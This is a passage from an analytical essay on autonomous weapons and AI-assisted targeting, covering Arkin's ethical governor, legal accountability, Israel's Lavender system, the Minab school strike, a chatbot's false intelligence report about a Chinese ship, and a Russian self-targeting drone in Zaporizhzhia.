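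The governor starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound guided bomb with a 90% chance of destroying the convoy. It rejects some release points because the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and others because the blast would damage the apartment building, which would cause too much harm. It then finds a point that spares both buildings and approves the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

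The drone also carried a missile that, in the team's invented weapons data, endangered civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The missile might have spared the taxi, but it had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. The governor moves to a weaker weapon only when the stronger one exceeds the damage limit, so it never tried the missile. A programmer had set this rule, which puts destroying the target ahead of further reducing the risk to civilians, before the drone took off.

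In another scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the team had chosen to classify cemeteries as cultural landmarks.

The governor is essentially an interlock whose conditions are legal rules, and it could be useful on weapons that people fire as well as autonomous ones. Médecins Sans Frontières had given the US military the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz before a US gunship attacked it in 2015. A governor on the gunship could have blocked the attack if someone had loaded those coordinates into it and the crew had been unable to switch it off.

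### Recognising civilians

The governor applies its rules to data from the robot's sensors and maps. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, or its map lacks a hospital, the governor can apply its rules correctly and still approve an unlawful attack. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately. Their simulation gave the drone correct identifications, so it tested the governor's rules but not the drone's ability to identify targets.

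Arkin replies that a robot can require more certainty before firing than a frightened soldier would, and can move closer or wait if it is unsure. This is an advantage if the machine's certainty is a good guide to its accuracy. But image-recognition software can be very confident and wrong, and then requiring more certainty gives little protection.

Drawing some legal distinctions is also harder than identifying an object. The law protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting. Bo, a researcher in international law, notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that many states recognise how difficult it is to train a system to identify such people. She adds that the law requires judgments about context as well as correct labels. For example, the prototype's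 rule on hospitals forbade attacking them under any circumstances, but in law a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy. A rule without that exception errs on the side of restraint, which may be wise, but commanders would probably want a way to override it.

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, believes that machines cannot make such judgments in close combat on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistaken engagement in Afghanistan in August 2009, when his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but his men shot at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded.

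Ramos thinks an AI system that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants a person to make the final decision. A soldier who sees a child crouching by a road has to work out whether the child is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, software only matches such a scene to statistical patterns, however much data it has. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sea or at high altitude, where there is less for them to misidentify.

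Ramos's experience does not clearly support either side. He was tired and under threat, which fits Arkin's argument, but he does not say that panic caused the mistake. All his information supported firing, and a robot with the same information might have fired too. But a robot might have had time to wait, and a governor that knew where every Ranger was could have blocked the shot. Ramos's claim that machines will never be able to judge such scenes is a prediction about future technology. He describes a failure of human judgment, which cannot show that machines would do worse.

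### Unlawful orders and permissive commanders

A soldier has a legal duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, and some soldiers do, but an ordinary autonomous weapon would have no mechanism for refusing. In 1968, when American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, some of the men refused to shoot. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and helped the villagers escape.

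A robot with an ethical governor might refuse more reliably than a soldier. It would not fear punishment or the contempt of its unit, and it would block a shot that broke its rules no matter who gave the order. Soldiers often don't resist. Before the ethics training, fewer than half of the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied said they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. But 34 of the 397 soldiers had seen a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so. The two figures may not cover the same incidents, but they suggest soldiers restrain one another more often than their reluctance to report implies.

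The machine's refusal depends on who controls its rules. Arkin's design lets people switch off individual rules and lets operators override the machine. The two-key permission stops one rogue officer from setting aside the laws of war, but it doesn't stop a government that holds both keys. A government that wants a massacre has to find enough soldiers willing to carry it out, and some may refuse, desert or talk. With robots, it might need only a few programmers and commanders, and one software change could remove the safeguard from every machine.

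James Dawes, a human rights scholar who has interviewed war criminals, makes a broader version of this argument in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes* (2022). He holds that atrocities generally result from systems rather than cruel personalities. Researchers who studied the perpetrators of the Holocaust found that most were ordinary people. Armies train soldiers to see the enemy as inferior, and violence becomes easier in small steps. Dawes argues that machines are products of the same systems. People will program and reprogram them, the software can absorb prejudices from its data, and killing from a greater distance will make victims seem less human.

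Arkin's list of causes includes several that fit this account, such as unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. He also shares the worry about distance, and writes of "numbed killing" by drone operators in Nevada. But he concludes that the machines need ethical limits. Dawes, writing for a group that campaigns for restrictions on autonomous weapons, doubts such limits would solve the problem.

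Both could be right about different crimes. A machine without rage might spare a prisoner whom an ordinary man, enraged by combat, would murder, even though the system that put the man there is also to blame. But Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, punishment and the belief that it will help them win, and observes that such thinking is alien to AI. This offers little reassurance, because these are often the policies of leaders, and a machine can carry out a policy without sharing the thinking behind it.

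Dawes's evidence about technology is weaker than his argument about orders. His examples of prejudiced software are a Google image program and an Amazon hiring tool, both from the 2010s and neither designed for war. He also cites an estimate that drone strikes away from battlefields killed more civilians than crewed aircraft did in conventional wars. The conditions were different, and people chose the drones' targets, so the comparison provides little evidence about autonomous weapons.

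A commander can weaken the governor without ordering a crime, by changing its settings. The prototype allows only low civilian damage when a target's importance is 2, but high damage when it is 5. Raising the convoy's score from 2 to 5 could therefore allow a strike that damaged the apartment building, with no change to the code. Lowering the certainty required to identify a target would have a similar effect. Armies can also set permissive limits for people, as journalists have reported the Israeli army did for officers using targeting software in Gaza.

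Defenders of the governor can reply that its limits are written down, so a lawyer could read them before a war and a court could examine them afterwards. That is harder to do with the private judgments of thousands of soldiers. Tightening one limit would also restrain every robot at once. But outsiders can check the limits only if the armed force discloses them, and armed forces usually keep such settings secret.

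### Who is guilty when a machine is wrong

A war crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. A soldier who shoots a woman he knows to be a civilian has committed a crime. If he sincerely believes she is an enemy fighter, the shooting is usually a mistake rather than a crime, though some international courts have treated recklessness as enough for guilt.

Suppose instead that an autonomous weapon identifies her as a fighter and kills her. The law does not treat the machine as having a mind. The officer who launched it expected it to attack fighters, and the programmer had never heard of her. If neither intended the killing or knew it would happen, the killing may fall outside the definition of a war crime. Bo also reports legal doubt about whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as the user's act. Critics call this an accountability gap.

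Heller (2023), a legal scholar who is sceptical of many objections to autonomous weapons, replies that such gaps already exist. Nobody goes to prison when a normally reliable missile malfunctions, or when a soldier attacks a car he mistakes for a tank. In a passage that Bo quotes, he argues that the gap from machines matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He thinks machines could narrow the gap because he expects them to misidentify fewer targets.

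Bo accepts that the gap exists but doesn't think states should treat it as inevitable. She doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no reliable statistics on human targeting errors. She also thinks it is misleading to separate the two kinds of error. A wrong strike may begin with a worker who mislabels a training image, continue with software that suggests the wrong target, and end with an officer who approves it in seconds, and the people involved can blame each other or the software.

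When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting. She expects prosecutors to rely more on whether people knowingly took risks or failed to supervise a system. But she warns that courts may blame the nearest person, as some air accident investigators have blamed pilots for failures of automated systems they barely controlled.

Others would hold senior people responsible. Reason's *Killer Robots* describes a proposal by the law professor Peter Margulies for a separate military command for autonomous weapons. Its officers would have to understand their machines' limits and answer for what the machines did. Another law professor, Duncan Hollis, argues that states and their representatives should answer for robots' violations as they should for soldiers' crimes. Such rules might discourage commanders from using unreliable weapons,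 but an officer who had tested a weapon properly and used it with care might still be innocent.

A test of Arkin's claim can mislead if it counts only war crimes, because the law distinguishes crimes from mistakes. Imagine that soldiers in a campaign murder three civilians and kill five more by mistake. Robots replace them in an identical campaign, murder nobody, and kill ten civilians by mistake. War crimes have fallen from three to none, but civilian deaths have risen from eight to ten. To know whether civilians were safer, a government would have to count unlawful firing and mistaken engagements together. Heller's comparison has the same weakness if it considers only how many deaths go unpunished, because punishing more people does not necessarily mean that fewer civilians have died.

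### Machine logs as a deterrent

Arkin suggests that robots working beside soldiers could record and report misconduct. He says their presence "might possibly" reduce crimes, but offers no evidence that it would.

Machines that record soldiers' actions could plausibly reduce war crimes. Many soldiers in the Army surveys said they would not report a comrade, but loyalty would not stop a machine from recording a crime. Soldiers may be less willing to commit one if they expect the recording to reach investigators. Automatic records can help investigators, as the tapes from the Vincennes did, but those tapes did not prevent the shooting.

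A robot's log deters people only if they believe someone will read it and act on it. Soldiers could leave the robot behind, cover its camera or delete the file, and their superiors could classify the evidence. Recordings may also miss what happens out of view, and a lawful shot can look like murder if the threat that prompted it wasn't recorded. Sending copies to investigators outside the unit would make tampering harder, though an armed force that wanted to protect its soldiers could still ignore the evidence.

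Logs might do more to restrain commanders. The governor could record who switched off a prohibition or raised a target's importance, and when. A commander could not then easily blame the resulting deaths on confusion in battle. Neither use of logs requires a robot that chooses its own targets. An unarmed drone or a helmet camera could record misconduct, and a weapon that a person fires could keep the same record of its settings.

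### No test in the field

Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. His team demonstrated the governor only in a simulator. No armed force is publicly known to have put one on a weapon in combat, or to have compared the crimes of autonomous weapons with those of soldiers doing the same job.

The automated weapons that armed forces already use are a poor substitute for such a test. The absence of revenge attacks by Patriot is weak evidence for Arkin's claim, because its crews were watching symbols on a screen and trying to stop missiles, which gave them little opportunity for revenge. His claim is mainly about soldiers who search houses, guard prisoners and patrol streets where they have lost friends. Testing it would require armed robots in those places, and they would first have to tell civilians from fighters well enough for a government to risk sending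 them.

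## Targets proposed by software and approved by people: Gaza, Minab and a Chinese ship

Arkin's governor would check a shot just before the weapon fired. By then, a decision-support system may have proposed the target and people may have approved it. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name the software proposed. In Iran, American missiles hit a school that a military database still listed as a naval facility. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

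### From data to a strike

A decision-support system produces candidate targets from data such as satellite photographs, intercepted calls, phone locations and older target lists. It may search for people or objects that resemble known targets, or it may take sites that analysts recorded years ago and rank them for a particular operation. Analysts, lawyers and commanders review the candidates, a commander approves some of them, and a crew fires. The weapon itself need not contain any AI. A cruise missile flies to the coordinates its crew has loaded, even if they are those of a school.

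An error can enter at any stage:

| Stage | How an error can enter | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A record is out of date, or a phone has a new owner | A date on every record and a fresh photograph |
| Proposing targets | The software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, or invents a fact | Evidence that the software did not use |
| Ranking and planning | A wrong target gets a high priority, a weapon and a time | A check that the site is still what the record describes |
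| Human review | The reviewer is rushed or reads only a summary | Time, access to the original evidence and the authority to refuse |
| Attack | The target has left, or civilians have arrived | A last look and a weapon that the crew can call off |

A long chain of reviewers can give less protection than it seems to, because each reviewer usually sees only what the previous one passed on. Somebody has to check a record against outside evidence, such as a new photograph, to discover that it is wrong.

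### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza told him about a program called Lavender. It gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program was trained to recognise habits of known militants, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with another militant, and then checked everyone else for them. At its peak it flagged about 37,000 people.

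The officers said intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found that about nine in ten did belong to the groups. About two weeks into the war, the army authorised wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and that the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. That check could catch only the mistake of targeting a woman. The officers said the program also flagged men who shared a militant's name, police and rescue workers whose communications resembled a militant's, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, most of whom would have passed the check.

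If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who did not belong to either group. If review caught none of them, about a hundred of every thousand people attacked from the list would have been wrongly listed. The army cannot have killed everyone on the list, because Gaza's health ministry had counted about 33,000 deaths, including women and children, by the time the investigation appeared. It is not known how many people died because of a wrong score, but the number could be large even if the army attacked only a small part of the list. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, so a strike on one wrongly listed person could kill a whole family.

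The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were misidentified, the true error rate could easily have been between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people wrongly listed. The officers said the length of the list depended on the score at which the army treated someone as a militant. Lowering that score would add people who resembled militants less closely, so the error rate among those added would probably be higher than in the original sample.

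Strikes could also go wrong when the name was correct. Another program alerted officers when a target entered his home, and the army often bombed him there, but sometimes he had left before the bomb fell.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a tool that found dangerous people by their resemblance to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021, and stressed that people made the final decisions. His account makes it hard to accept the army's denial that it used such a system, unless the army meant that suggesting names does not count as identifying militants.

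The lecture doesn't cover how carefully officers checked the names during the later war. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack. That supports the officers' account of the limits on civilian deaths, but they are still the only source for the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds. No outside body is publicly known to have examined Lavender or its results.

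There is no human error rate to compare with either. Officers compiling the same list by hand might have made more mistakes, especially just after an attack that had killed people they knew. One of Abraham's sources said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's first premise. But Abraham's sources also said that before this war the army had reserved attacks on people at home for senior commanders, whom it investigated at length. Software made it practical to include thousands of junior militants. Even if it was as accurate as an officer, it greatly increased the number of attacks in which a mistake could occur.

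More careful checking would have been feasible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each, which 80 officers could complete in about ten working days. Ten minutes might not be enough to establish whether someone is a fighter, but an officer could at least listen to a recording or check who was using the phone.

### The school at Minab

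Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. In March, Military Times cited UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two other counts. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died.

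Satellite photographs show that in 2013 the school building and a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps were in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) noted that the school also had a website and was labelled on online maps.

The US government has not published a finding. In March, news organisations reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had blamed a "targeting mistake" by US Central Command based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a full investigation by a general from outside the command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.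 By October the investigation's report had been almost complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release has been reported since.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, but if it is right, the Minab strike was an unlawful firing as well as a mistaken engagement.

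### How the old record survived

More detailed explanations come from unnamed officials, and much of the coverage is based on interviews by two news organisations, CNN and Bloomberg. The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. Officials who had worked on the investigation described a series of small failures, beginning with a record that still classified the site as a Guard Corps facility.

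An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note about them in a tool that did not connect to the main target database, so the people drawing up the strike list never saw it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was already 10 or 20 years old, so outdated records were a problem long before the Pentagon made AI central to its targeting.

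The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Someone who looked carefully at the old imagery might therefore have spotted the mistake, although the military may have had a less clear view of the site.

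In July 2026 CNN reported that the targeting system had warned its users that some Iranian records were years out of date and needed review. Three of CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. Two of those sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of the CNN story, adds that a target with such a warning needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the list.

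Before the attack, analysts were trying to update thousands of records, starting with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites were a lower priority and went largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order made sense for protecting American troops, since a missile launcher can move and fire within minutes. But a building's use can change, and a mistake about a building can kill far more civilians than a mistake about a launcher in the desert.

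American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It isn't known whether Central Command vetted the school at Minab before the attack, though a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign. Reviewers had looked at the building several times over the years without updating its record. The Los Angeles Times reported that no member of the command's civilian-harm team reviewed it before the strike. Hegseth's cuts had reduced that team from ten people to one, and commanders had not involved it in the planning. The officials were not sure that a review by the team would have raised doubts about the site.

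### What Maven did

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and radar. Officers use it to choose targets, match them with weapons and follow the attack. According to Military Times, it also contains Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

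The Pentagon has publicly confirmed only the general use of AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported. He did not link any tool to the school in that statement. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

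The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a more limited role for Maven. They said the school was already misclassified as a naval base when it was entered into Maven, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. If so, Maven helped turn someone else's mistake into a plan of attack. It is unclear how much of the recommendation came from an AI model and how much from the staff using the software.

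Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. This would be an unusual form of automation bias. The Patriot crews trusted a computer to do what it was designed to do, whereas some staff at Central Command seem to have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. Because Maven flagged no problem, they may have thought the site had passed the check.

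CNN's report does not fully fit this explanation, because commanders who approved a target despite a warning had not simply trusted the machine too much. The two accounts may describe different people. A commander could have overridden the warning while the list was being drawn up, and staff who later saw the site in Maven could have assumed its data was sound. If so, the warning should have stayed with the target so that every later reviewer could see it.

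Military Times also quotes a low accuracy figure for Maven, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in poor conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. These figures were about two years old at the time of the strike, and image recognition has since improved. They also have little relevance to Minab, where the error was a wrong label in a database. Even perfect image recognition would not have helped unless someone had given the program a recent picture of the school.

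### Would AI have noticed the school?

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter this information in the database. Software can read far more than analysts can, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Former officers told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike and sent anything odd to image-comparison software. But reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to do so.

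Palantir's later changes to Maven give this argument some support. The company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, so software can probably do this job. But that person did not say how many wrong targets it had found, how many it had missed or how many good targets it had questioned. Palantir also added the feature only after the strike, and having a useful check does not guarantee that anyone will run it.

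CNN's account weakens Albergotti's argument, because the existing system had already flagged the records as old, and a commander in a hurry might have ignored an AI warning too. The best argument for AI here is that it might have shown the commander what was wrong, whereas the existing system could only flag a possible problem. Much of the data on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a warning about age probably appeared often and gave little information about any one site. A strike would have been much harder to approve after a warning that the building had a playground, a website and a label on online maps.

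Critics of rapid targeting put more weight on the schedule. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff in earlier conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. Commanders could have used the time saved to check the sites, but they apparently used it to attack more of them sooner.

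Maven did not set that schedule, and a government in the same hurry could have used those old records to choose targets without it. But planners working by hand might have had to choose fewer sites, and they might have noticed problems while assembling the files. Neither side can show what would have happened without the software.

American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building, and databases that should have protected the embassy still listed its old address. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the location before the strike, but it went ahead. This was the only target the CIA proposed in the whole campaign, so the error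 cannot be blamed on the volume of targets.

The Minab strike combined the old problem of outdated records with a far larger number of targets. If the school was the only wrongly identified site among the 1,000 targets on the first day, the error rate was only 0.1%, yet more than 150 people died. The true rate could be higher, because other outdated records may have led to wrong strikes that nobody has reported.

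The evidence so far suggests that the lack of a compulsory recheck mattered more than whether a person or a program was better at recognising schools. A rule built into the database could have kept any site with an old record off the strike list until someone attached a recent photograph. Looking up 1,000 sites on an online map, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, or one working day for ten analysts. A proper review takes longer, but at Minab even this quick check might have been enough. If the analysts had not finished in time, the first attack would have been smaller, and commanders who feared Iran's response might have refused to accept that.

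### A hearing in Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped. The Lavender officers' account and the reports from Minab support that warning, since people had approved the targets in each case.

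The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for the hearing, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing included no response to the warning from those who use the systems. The commission cannot write legislation, but the House and Senate were separately considering defence bills that would force the Pentagon to hand over its report on Minab.

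### The Chinese ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN reported an AI error that people had caught (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the claim was false.

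An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

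The second use of AI made the first harder to detect. An officer who sees an answer in a chat window knows where it came from and may doubt it. A standard report has the headings and formal language that officers expect from trained analysts, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that military decision-makers are used to trusting such documents. Until recently, writing one took some work, so the format was weak evidence that a person had thought about the contents. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not the contents are true. The secret sources probably made this worse, because some readers could not have looked them up.

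Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the intelligence behind the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. It is unclear what prompted them to look. They may have been more careful because the ship was Chinese and a mistake could have led to a confrontation with a nuclear power. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

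Nobody fired, so this was a near miss. One of CNN's sources said that it "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding party might have searched the ship, found nothing and left after a diplomatic protest, or it might have met resistance and opened fire. The evidence that the report was wrong is stronger than the evidence about what would have followed, since four people familiar with the episode spoke to CNN.

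Analysts wrote false intelligence reports long before chatbots existed, and polished formatting could hide their mistakes too. But a chatbot can produce a specific, confident claim that appears in no source, and a busy analyst can pass it on with little effort. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says newer models invent facts less often than older ones. It is not known which model the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that distinction may not matter much, calling most internal tools "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

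### No common way to check

CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. They did not say how many, and they would not have known about errors that nobody caught. They also said the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no single standard for checking the tools' output.

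The Pentagon's general principles for using AI responsibly call for human judgment, but they don't specify which documents an analyst should open. A more useful rule would require analysts to state in every report where AI had contributed, link each important claim to its original source, and name the person who had read that source. An officer reading about the ship could then have checked the word "nuclear" against the manifest. Such a rule would slow analysts down, and some would fill in the fields without reading anything, but it would leave a record of who claimed to have checked each source.

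Common guidance could set a minimum standard for evidence without requiring every command to use the same software. Different commands need different tools, and one shared program could spread the same fault to all of them.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate both Minab and the ship. In a letter reported in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they called for standards strong enough to keep all AI-generated errors out of intelligence reports. That is probably impossible to guarantee, just as no agency can guarantee reports free of human error. They also described Minab as a case where an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data. This is consistent with what the officials told Bloomberg, but it leaves out the commanders who reportedly overrode the warnings.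 An inspector general with access to the targeting system's logs could establish who saw those warnings and when.

### What the reviewers looked at

People approved the action in all three cases, Gaza, Minab and the ship, but are known to have gone back to the underlying evidence only for the ship.

| | Gaza | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Scored people as likely militants | Organised and ranked sites from existing records | Misidentified the cargo, then formatted the report |
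| Where the error began | In the scores, according to the officers | In an old database entry | In the chatbot's answer |
| What reviewers are known to have checked | Mainly whether the target was a man | No check of the site's current use | The intelligence behind the report |
| Result | An unknown number of wrongly identified people killed | More than 150 people dead | Nobody hurt |

The number of decisions may explain much of the difference. The officials dealing with the ship had one unusual operation to consider. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets in a day, and each name from Lavender was one of tens of thousands. A commander can ask to see the original evidence for one ship, but nobody can do that alone for 1,000 targets. Software that proposes more targets therefore requires more reviewers, or other software to check its proposals.

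A mistake about the ship also risked a crisis for the United States, while a mistake in Gaza or Minab mainly endangered the civilians living there. If that is why officials took a second look at the ship, checks that depend on a commander's own sense of danger will tend to protect the citizens of powerful countries best. Compulsory checks would also cover targets such as a school.

Even the successful review came late, after the false report had passed through the analyst, the intelligence system and the officers who ordered the aircraft to take off. The officials had a chance to correct the mistake because a boarding takes time to prepare and an officer can call it off by radio. They might not have had that chance if the same report had led to a missile strike.

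## A drone that chose its own target: Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that nobody had approved the drone's exact target. Operators had sent it to the gas station, and its software had then selected an object there, probably a propane tank, with no human involvement after launch. In Gaza and at Minab, by contrast, people had approved the targets that software presented to them.

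### What the wreckage showed

According to Meduza's detailed summary of the article, *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced model shaped like a small aeroplane. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wrecked Molniyas from the attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained a Jetson Orin, a computer the size of a bank card that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Russia had left the data on it unencrypted. Ukrainian specialists found stored images of the terrain, and code that they said showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

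The case for autonomous targeting depends mainly on the code, which only Ukrainian specialists are publicly known to have read. Reporters saw and photographed two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its own, but this doesn't show what the computers did. The missing antennas don't prove much either, because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without a radio could simply be following a preset route.

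It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza refers to the computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* places the computers in the wreckage of other drones. The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. It is an inference from the other drones that this one carried the same software, and a further inference that it was heading for a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, this was the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians.

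The inference is still reasonable. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had already described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reported that Ukrainian units said they first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia in late June. But all of these witnesses are on the Ukrainian side.

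A Russian source confirms the campaign against gas stations, but not that any drone chose its own target. A week after the attack, the military analyst Alexei Leonkov told the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru that Russia was burning out Ukrainian gas stations within a 100-kilometre zone, and that the growing fuel shortage was hurting Ukraine's army (*Следом прилетает ракета*, 2026). He described reconnaissance drones passing targets to attack drones in real time with help from AI, which doesn't fit a drone that has no radio.

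### From launch to impact

A self-targeting drone of this kind works in four stages:

1. **Flight to the area.** A person loads a destination before launch. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation, so the drone compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes this method in another Russian drone, the V2U, and the terrain images on the Molniya's computer suggest that it does the same.
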